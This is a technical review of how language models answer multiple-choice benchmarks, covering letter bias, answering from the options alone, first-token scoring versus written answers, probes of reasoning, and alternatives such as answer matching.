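Greater accuracy also seems to reduce the number of unstable answers more than it reduces the preference for certain letters. Accuracy had a rank correlation of only −0.33 with how unevenly the unstable answers were spread across the letters. A better model has fewer close decisions that a preference could settle, but it may still lean towards certain letters in those that remain.

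The choice of labels and punctuation still has some effect in recent models. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 formats for questions about images and rotated the options so that their order couldn't explain the differences. On V*Bench, the accuracy of GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%, and that of GPT-5.2-nano from 57.2% to 61.4%. The range narrowed with model size in Qwen2.5-VL, from 9.1 points for the 7B version to 2.7 for the 32B, but widened in Gemma 3, from 3.9 points for the 4B version to 5.9 for the 27B.

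Part of the cause is how a model splits text into tokens. In some formats, the opening bracket and the letter form a single token, so the token for the letter alone never appears in the prompt. The model then has to output a token that it can't copy from the list. Several models did worse in such formats. Gemma 3 always keeps the letter separate, and its smaller version had the most stable accuracy of the seven models in the main comparison.

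### Answering from the options alone

The other shortcut is to use only the option texts to pick an answer. In an options-only test, the evaluator deletes the question and asks the model to choose. If the options contained no clues to the answer, accuracy would be about 25% with four options.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave this test to Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, with solved examples in each prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common correct letter would have. The best result was 58.5%, for Llama on HellaSwag.

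*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) shows that newer models can do this too, even without solved examples. All 12 models scored well above chance on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA (a set of graduate-level questions) when given only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason helped only slightly.

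The test measures how much the options reveal about the answer. GPT-5 scored 55.7%, but it may answer those same questions properly, without a shortcut, when it has the full prompt. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how models use the information in the options.

### Memorised questions

To check whether models had seen the test questions during training, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger wrote three prompts that include the question but give no help in choosing a letter. One gives all four options the correct text, another lists the four labels without text, and the third leaves out the options. A model that remembers the correct letter could still answer correctly, but across all the models and datasets only one result was above the baseline, and only barely.

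This is good evidence that the model has not memorised the answers' letters, but weaker evidence that it has not memorised their texts. A model that had learned "copper" as the answer to a familiar question, but not its letter, would fail all three prompts and might still recognise "copper" in an options-only test.

### Cues in the options

Some options may look right or wrong on their own, perhaps because of their style or a word such as "always". Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested this by showing a model one option at a time, without the question, and asking whether that option was correct. If the model accepted the right option and two others, for example, it scored one third, as if it had guessed among the three.

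On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower with single options than when they saw all the options together, so they must get some information from comparing them. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options. HellaSwag may be unusually easy to exploit because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style alone could reveal the answer.

The 2025 study gives an example of a cue that works only when the options are compared. The question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

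This kind of choice is hard to explain if the model stores a score on each option as it reads. The car engine comes first in the list, so its tokens can't record that the other three items belong in a kitchen. The model has to compare the items later, either at the tokens that follow or in its written reasoning.

### Inferring the missing question

A model could also work out what the question probably was and then answer it. The 2024 study tested this by having the model write a question to fit the options and then answer that question. In 11 of 12 cases, the model did better with its own question than with a random one from the same test, so the inferred questions contained useful information.

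The researchers then read 50 of Llama's successful attempts on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question that Llama had written, and 42% of these questions had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions from 50 unsuccessful attempts had the same meaning as the original. Recovering the original question seems to matter a great deal, because a person who used Google to answer inferred questions that were answerable but different from the original scored 29.3%, only slightly better than guessing.

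Newer models recover the question much more often. In the 2025 study, researchers read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. When a model tried to infer the question and chose the right option, its question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose the wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. The models also recalled facts, ruled out options that were false on their own and looked for patterns. They used superficial cues more often when they chose the wrong option.

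Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In one of the researchers' three checks, GPT-5 correctly identified a model's chosen option from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The reasoning is therefore consistent with the answer, but this doesn't prove that it produced the answer. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that some models recovered a question because they had seen it in training, although none of the inferred questions matched the original word for word.

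A model that sees only the options can pick the odd one out, such as the only item not found in a kitchen, without the knowledge the question was meant to test. Inferring the question still takes some of that knowledge. To separate the two cases, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed benchmark questions, asks a model to answer from the options and guess the missing question. It then uses a second prompt to check whether the guess means the same as the original, or at least whether someone who could answer one could probably answer the other.

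## Answers written as text or after reasoning

Most of the experiments on heads and layers examine the single letter a model predicts straight after the prompt. But a chatbot usually replies with at least a sentence, and a reasoning model, trained to write out its working, may write several pages before it answers. When the model produces its letter later in the text, it can use everything it has written so far as well as the prompt.

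### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

Letter scoring returns a label even if the model would start its reply with "Sure" instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often that label matches the answer the model then writes. They told six chat models to choose an option and reply with a single letter. For each MMLU question, they recorded the most probable label at the first token, let the model write its full reply, and used a trained classifier to identify which option the model chose in that reply.

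| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy by first letter | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Accuracy differs much less than the answers do, because changing the method can turn wrong answers into right ones as well as right ones into wrong ones, or replace one wrong answer with another. Refusals add to the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, yet letter scoring still returned a letter for each.

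The prompt can also affect the first letter more than the written answer. For survey questions about public issues, Wang and colleagues tried a prompt with a sample question that ended in "Answer: C". The first-letter method then returned C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers varied more. When the prompt only told the model to start with a letter, the first-letter method returned C 32% of the time.

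In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared how stable the two kinds of answer are when the options are reordered. They measured the entropy of a model's answers over several orders, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same text and 2 if it chooses all four options equally often.

| Model | Disagreement | Entropy, first letter | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
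| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were more stable than first letters only in the models where the two often disagreed. In the two models with the most disagreement, written answers also showed less letter preference than first letters corrected with PriDe. This suggests that some of the selection bias in early chat models came from reading the labels at a token where the model wasn't about to output one. Gemma, for example, usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading its letter two tokens later gave a slightly more stable result, but the written answer was still more stable.

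### First letters in newer models

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found the same problem in newer models and described two causes. A model may start with a word that isn't an option letter, or with a valid letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". They put a phrase ending in "my answer is:" at the start of the model's reply, so that a letter is the natural next token.

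With this phrase, Gemma 2 9B's first-letter accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and Qwen 2 7B's only from 68.9% to 69.1%. The phrase contains no information about the questions, so Gemma's score without it must have greatly understated how many questions the model could answer. Many studies of internal mechanisms use prompts that end in "Answer: (" or something similar, which has much the same effect, so they probably traced letters that the models would have written.

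The scored answer can also differ from the written one because of how the text is split into tokens. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that Llama often answers "(B)" and has a single token for "(B". A scoring rule that ignored such tokens disagreed with the written answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original model and 19.7% for one fine-tuned version. Adding the probabilities of all the tokens for each letter doesn't fully solve this. In an invented example, if "B" with and without a space has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and "(C" has 0.40, the totals favor B, but a model that always writes its most probable token will write "(C".

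*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scoring can fail badly. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers to choose from. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The scoring rule still returned a forecast based on the five numbers, although their combined probability was almost zero. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers. In letter scoring, this check would catch a reply that starts with "Sure", but not one that starts with "A possible answer", because "A" is also an option letter.

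### Choices that are readable before the reasoning

A model may favour an option before it writes the first word of its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), using five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two options, one meaning yes and the other no, in random order. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

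The researchers took the model's vectors at that last colon and averaged them separately for questions it went on to answer yes and no. The difference between the two averages served as a probe:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

They scored each new question by how closely its vector pointed along $w$. They measured success with AUC, the chance that a question the model later answers yes scores higher than one it later answers no. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

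They also tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning. For 50 correct responses per task, they replaced the reasoning with "..." or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
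| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.961 | 10% | 42% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 10% | 36% |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, and the model usually reached the same answer without the reasoning. But false reasoning still changed most of the answers, so the early answer wasn't final.

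Because the options came in random order, the probe reads the content of the choice, such as "plausible", not its letter or position. This fits the assembly account, but the researchers trained the probe only on content, so it can't show whether the letter was also available at that point.

Cox and colleagues then added multiples of $w$ to the model's vectors as it wrote. In most cases, this changed the answer far more often than adding random vectors of the same length did. Sometimes the model invented a fact to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But they steered every token of the reply, including those that state the answer, so they may have changed the final answer directly instead of an earlier choice. In GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, the same steering had almost no effect, even on anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9.

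### The choice during long reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the final letter through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point, they tried to predict the letter in three ways:

- A probe combined the internal vectors from the tokens written so far.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
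- A second language model read the text so far and named the answer if the text had settled on one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final letter well from the start, long before it could be read from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and generally improved together. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout.

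An early match is unsurprising on easy questions because a model would usually give the same answer with or without reasoning. It doesn't show that the model would ignore a good reason to change its answer. In one response about Python, the probe's confidence in option B reached 90%. The model then reasoned that B was right only for an older version, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

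A probe might also predict the answer only because the model is about to mention that option. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) therefore trained separate probes for the final answer and for the next option the model would mention. In an artificial reasoning task, they applied the probes to Qwen3.5-4B's internal state just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

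On MMLU, however, the final answer was easier to decode than the next letter. In Qwen3-8B, the final-answer probe scored 62.8 percentage points above its baseline at layer 22, and the next-letter probe scored 23.0 points above its own. The final-answer probe was 40.2 points above its baseline even before any letter had appeared in the reasoning. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

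The MMLU experiment also tested the probe on 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, a test Wong and colleagues didn't report for their early winner signal. The probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it tracks the model's choice rather than the correct answer, at least during reasoning.

In the artificial task, Han and colleagues also copied the whole layer-20 state from just before the model named one candidate to just before it named another. This changed the next candidate it named in 70% of cases, but the final answer in only 0.5%.

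Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested when three reasoning models settle on an answer by cutting off their reasoning after each sentence and making them answer. The questions covered mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. This often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. These figures describe only questions where reasoning helped, because the researchers left out those that a model could answer correctly without it.

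They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, which have no answer options. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept all the text and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

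Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since heavy changes to this text altered 28% of the answers. The boundary shows when the model would give its final answer if stopped, but later text can still change that answer.

### Showing the options before, after or not during reasoning

With the options in view, a model can use its reasoning to work from them as well as from the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much this helps with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared three main procedures:

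1. The model sees the question and options, reasons, and chooses.
2. The model sees only the question, reasons, and gives its own answer.
3. The model sees only the question and reasons, then sees the options and must choose a letter without further reasoning.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. Some of this gap comes from lucky guesses. With $k$ options, the researchers adjusted for guessing by calculating

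$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right),$$

where $A_{\text{options}}$ is accuracy with the options in view and $A_{\text{free}}$ is accuracy without them. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without. Guessing on the 40% it missed would add 10 points, so the remaining advantage is 20 points. Nearly every model still had an advantage after this adjustment.

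Another possible explanation is that the model works out an answer from the question and picks the closest option. Among questions that reasoning models answered correctly only when given the options, they did this about 23% of the time. Most of the gain from having the options must therefore have come from using them in some other way.

The third procedure lets a model use the options only after it has finished reasoning. Raman and colleagues compared it with the first, after adjusting for guessing and for what each model could achieve from the options alone. They also gave the third procedure credit for any question the model had answered correctly in its own words. All but one of the models still did better when they could reason with the options in view. The researchers had to exclude most reasoning models, which always reason again before choosing, but they could include Qwen3 by switching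 off its second round of reasoning.

A further test replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". This statement was true in a quarter of the four-option questions. When it was true, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it only 58% of the time. The model probably couldn't solve some of the questions it missed, but we would also expect this result if it often looked for the best available option instead of checking its own answer.

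The model reasons after it has read all the options, so reasoning could help with comparisons that are hard to make while reading them. The model can test each option against the question, rule some out and compare the rest. The accuracy results fit this explanation, but Raman and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal computations.

### Which findings about heads and layers apply here

These experiments show which layers the final answer can be read from, but not which layers produce it. Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer letter from the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS 120B's. Their probe had to combine many tokens, because linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. Han and colleagues read the final answer at layers 22 and 31 of Qwen3-8B.

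None of these studies tested the heads that select an option or fetch its letter in single-letter replies. They also didn't test Haiku's correct-answer features, the position pointer in *MIB* or Olmo's late labelling step. It is therefore unknown whether any of these work the same way after a model has reasoned.

Whether the model uses its option-selecting heads for the final answer may depend on how the reasoning ends. If it ends with "so copper is the metal", the model still has to find copper's label, and these heads could do this. If it ends with "so B is right", a head could copy B from the reasoning without reading the options again. The model would then have matched copper to B earlier, when it first wrote the letter. Switching off the option-selecting heads at that point, and separately at the final answer, would show where the model needs them.

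## What multiple-choice benchmark scores measure

A multiple-choice score is the share of questions for which the evaluator recorded the right letter. It is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model can give the wrong label for an answer it knows, or find the right label by guessing or using a clue in the options. Models with very different abilities can therefore get the same score.

### Two ways to score 47.5%

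Suppose each question has $n$ options. Let $k$ be the share of questions whose answer the model knows, and $b$ the chance that it gives the right label for an answer it knows. Suppose also that the model picks a letter at random whenever it doesn't know the answer or fails to find the label. Its expected accuracy is then

$$A = kb + \frac{1-kb}{n}.$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers but finds the right label for only half of them answers 30% of the questions correctly from knowledge. If it guesses at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is 0.30 + 0.70/4 = 47.5%. A model that knows only 30% of the answers but always finds the right label for them also scores 47.5%.

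Solving the formula for $kb$ gives $(nA-1)/(n-1)$, so the score determines only the product of knowledge and labelling. To separate them, an evaluator needs another estimate of $b$. The colour-copying task can provide one because its prompts state the answer, so $k = 1$. A model with $b = 0.5$ would score 62.5% on that task, and one with $b = 1$ would score 100%. This works only if $b$ is the same on both tests, which is doubtful. In Olmo, for instance, the right label had a smaller lead on harder questions.

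The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing, but models can often rule out some options even when they can't identify the answer. A model that can't identify any answer outright, but can rule out two of the four options on 90% of the questions, also scores 47.5% on average by guessing among the options that remain.

Labelling failures may not produce random letters either. Suppose a model identifies copper as the right answer but fails to match it to B. If it always gives another option's label in such cases, it gets all of those questions wrong. With $k = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, its accuracy would be 40% instead of 47.5%. A model that falls back on A matches random guessing only if A is the right answer a quarter of the time. If A is right 40% of the time, the model gets 40% of the questions where it falls back on A right.

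Clues in the options can also raise the score. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. If a model got 39% of the MMLU questions it couldn't otherwise answer, a score of 47.5% would mean that $kb$ was about 14%, not 30%. This estimate is pessimistic because a model that sees the question may not use such clues.

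### Text scoring and rival wordings

Text scoring avoids the labelling problem because the evaluator compares the probabilities of the option texts. But a model spreads its probability over every way of wording an answer, and only one wording is on the list. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Puddle" can then score higher than "whirlpool bath" even if the model gives baths in general a much higher probability.

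To stop rare phrases from losing out, they divide an option's probability by the probability of the same text after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". The table shows how much the scoring rule mattered for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Corrected for wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
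| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Each rule gives the best result on one of these tests. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange regardless of the text before them, while right answers in ARC-Easy are often stock phrases. Dividing by the neutral probability removes information that helps on both tests. A text score therefore depends partly on how natural the options sound.

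It is less clear how much of the problem comes from rival wordings. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, by reversing the prompts. For a question about why a bar closed, they measured how probable each reason ("it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM") made the text about the bar closing, instead of comparing the probabilities of the reasons themselves. The scored text is then the same for both options, so their wordings no longer compete. The results were mixed, though Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason for the poor raw scores. Reversing the prompts improved the raw scores of four of the eight models, but the largest model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Its corrected score on the original prompts was 89.2%, so the correction must do more than remove competition.

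Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that rival wordings of an option can't change the answer when the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other texts share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, adding it to "puddle" would give only 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

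A language model may split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "bath" and "bathtub", so the listed wording can score too low. "Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy" shows that this competition usually couldn't have changed the model's answer once the prompt listed the options and included a few solved examples. With two examples, it could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. But for some base models, including OPT 30B, accuracy fell substantially when the options appeared in the prompt. These models put more probability on the listed answers but were worse at choosing between them.

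### How OLMES chooses a format

The scoring format can change how far apart two models appear. Gu and colleagues compared published ARC-Challenge scores for the same models. On a public leaderboard that used text scoring, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%, a gap of less than one point. In Meta's own figures, which used letter scoring, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points.

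Their standard, OLMES, requires evaluators to run both formats and report the higher score. The higher score is usually the text score for weak base models and the letter score for strong ones. Text scoring understates what strong models can do, partly because it can't properly handle options such as "none of the above". OLMES also fixes other choices that can change a score. Every model sees the same five solved examples, and the standard specifies a text-scoring correction for each test. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA use a correction like that of Holtzman and colleagues, while for MMLU and HellaSwag, evaluators divide each option's score by its number of characters.

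Taking the higher score prevents an evaluator from reporting 25% for a model that has learned the subject but can't answer by letter. But two scores in the same column may then come from different tasks. On ARC-Challenge, StableLM2 1.6B scores 50.6% by letter and Falcon 7B scores 49.7% by text. Only StableLM2's prompt listed the options, so the 0.9-point difference is very little evidence of which model has learned more science.

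### When the format changes the ranking

Rosenthal and colleagues tested 48 combinations of labels and punctuation and found that the format affects some models more than others, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. On one set of questions, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points, though they chose that pair of formats to show the worst case. On two other sets, the top model stayed the same but the order below it changed.

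They also compared smaller and larger models of the same family on V*Bench:

| Smaller and larger model | Average accuracy | Formats in which the smaller model won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B | 77.4% and 80.5% | 7 of 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 34.4% and 45.1% | 0 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2-nano and GPT-5.2-mini | 59.7% and 70.1% | 0 of 48 |

The two gaps of about 10 points held in every format, but the gap of 3 points didn't. This is only one test, but it suggests that readers should be cautious about small differences measured in a single format.

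The order of the options matters in a similar way for weaker models, but has almost no effect in the strongest recent ones. Ok, Park and Lee measured an average difference of 16.7 points between an open model's worst and best label. A difference that large could easily reorder a leaderboard if most of the right answers were at a few labels.

Training on the format can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the Gamayun Team's comparison on MMLU, Olmo 2 1B led Llama 3.2 1B by 11.4 points before instruction tuning and trailed it by 4.4 points afterwards. The ranking of the base models probably depended more on which one had learned to answer with option letters than on which one had learned more facts.

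### Grading free answers against a reference

Evaluators can avoid both labels and clues by leaving out the options and letting the model write its own answer. Such answers have always been hard to grade because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply matches the reference in meaning. The second model doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

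They first tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of questions on which two grading methods agree, and $m$ is the average share they mark correct. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on answers from Qwen2.5 7B.

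| Grading method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Text scoring | 0.07 |

Lucky guesses alone don't explain the low $\pi$ for multiple choice. The model answered about 52% of the questions correctly without options. If it had got all of those right with options and guessed among four on the rest, $\pi$ would be about 0.75. The options must have helped in other ways, for example by letting the model rule out answers or choose the one closest to its own result. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was marked right with options but wrong without them.

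Judging each option separately gave a total accuracy of about 50%, close to the true figure, but it often gave credit for the wrong questions. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have missed this. Agreement was very low for text scoring, even though it looks closer to free writing than letter scoring does. Text scoring ranks fixed texts without letting the model work through the problem, which may explain why the method did so badly on mathematics.

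For subjects without automatic checking, people graded about 800 replies from each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scoring and judges without a reference answer agreed with the graders clearly less.

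The rankings also changed when Chandak and colleagues graded free answers. Several smaller commercial chat models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, while some open models, including a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, moved down. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored about 60%. If that model guessed among four options on the other 40% of questions, it would gain only 10 points.

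These results apply to questions with a single, clear answer. An automatic filter kept about 5,500 of the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and the human graders then approved only 493 of a sample of 800. Law, psychology and history lost many questions, so a free-answer score covers a narrower set of subjects. Matching also depends on a correct reference answer. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague replies or several answers at once.

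### Newer comparisons with and without options

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses both multiple-choice and short-answer questions to test what models know about English and Kiswahili. Each question appears in only one format, so the benchmark can't show how the format changes a score, and a fair comparison needs the same questions in both formats.

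In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost between 24 and 40 points. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the free answers, and a human expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked.

Guessing on the missed questions would raise the score from 50.9% to about 63%, which leaves 19 points of the 31-point drop to explain. Some of the remaining gap must come from questions that nobody could answer without seeing the answer options, because the researchers used every question from their three test sets. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions before comparing formats. The 31-point drop therefore overstates how much medical knowledge the models lack.

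Larger models led smaller ones by 10.1 points with answer options and by 13.4 points without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones. A weaker model knows fewer answers, so it has more chances to guess right. Guessing among four options would by itself shrink a 13.4-point gap to about 10 points, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that small models are better at using the options.

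The two largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 points, were in the two models specialised for medicine. The researchers suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but two models from the same family, Google's MedGemma, are too few to support a general claim. On one of the three test sets, the smaller model also lost only 28.4 points, close to the average.

The researchers also tested whether the models might have seen the questions before, by showing them the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. Success rates ranged from 9.3% to 26.8%. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points when shown the options and 14.5 points when not. This could reflect memory, but easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Each model answered 56% to 71% of the questions correctly but couldn't reconstruct them. Memory of the exact questions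 is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score, although a model may have seen a question that it can't reproduce.

A near-perfect multiple-choice score can accompany poor free-form answers. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% on the English multiple-choice version. For a sample of 59 questions, the researchers also asked models to explain the answer in two to four sentences, and native speakers graded the replies. Most models showed serious gaps in cultural knowledge, even in English. Explaining an answer demands more than naming it, so the two tests differ in more than whether the model sees options. Still, a score of 99% on the multiple-choice test doesn't show that a model can explain the customs it covers.

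When the whole multiple-choice prompt was in Igbo, the same Llama model scored 46.1%. It could choose the right answers and label them in English, so the language must have caused most of the drop. The formula for $k$ and $b$ has no term for understanding the question, but a low score in a less common language may mean that the model didn't understand it.

### Collecting the answers

Developers still report multiple-choice results. In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues cited recent model releases from Alibaba and Google, among others, as examples. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the second generation of Olmo models, follows OLMES for the base models. It uses ten tests, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and reports the better of the two formats for each. Some newer tests already use a model to match answers to a reference. One of these is Humanity's Last Exam,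 a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

For base models, evaluators usually read the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. A chat or reasoning model normally writes a reply, and a program then searches it for the answer letter. Lelièvre and colleagues search with six text patterns. If none of them fits, another model reads the reply and decides whether it gives the right letter. If that fails too, they leave the question out of the score and report how many they left out.

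Most models never needed the second step, but it made a large difference for a few. For the 137 English questions, the table shows three ways of treating replies that the program couldn't read. The first column follows from the published counts, and Lelièvre and colleagues report the other two.

| Model | Counted as wrong | Left out | Read by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.3% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
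| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.0% | 53.6% | 48.9% |

No simple rule for missing answers is fair to both Claude and Qwen. Counting unreadable replies as wrong would have lowered Claude's score by about 25 points, although all 34 of its recovered answers were right. Leaving them out would have inflated Qwen's score, since its recovered answers were mostly wrong.

A limit on reply length can lower scores even more. Uzor and colleagues first allowed 300 tokens for each multiple-choice reply, including any reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B often reached the limit before giving an answer, and 11,826 of its 19,536 replies were empty. The researchers couldn't repeat the test because the provider no longer offered the model, so they counted these replies as wrong. The model's highest possible score was therefore 39.5%. GPT-OSS 120B had the same problem with 5,640 replies, but it gave a valid letter every time when they raised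 the limit to 4,000 tokens.

### Reasons to keep multiple choice

Multiple choice remains in use despite these problems because its grading is objective. Once the evaluator has a letter, nobody has to decide whether "whirlpool bath" and "bathtub" mean the same thing. Grading free answers requires such decisions, and the list of accepted answers may be incomplete. While developing their short-answer questions, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models gave a valid synonym missing from the list.

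A letter is also harder to fake. Chandak and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching scores, so that doing well only on answer matching raises suspicion. Letter and text scoring are also useful during training, when a base model can't yet write good answers but its probabilities already contain some information.

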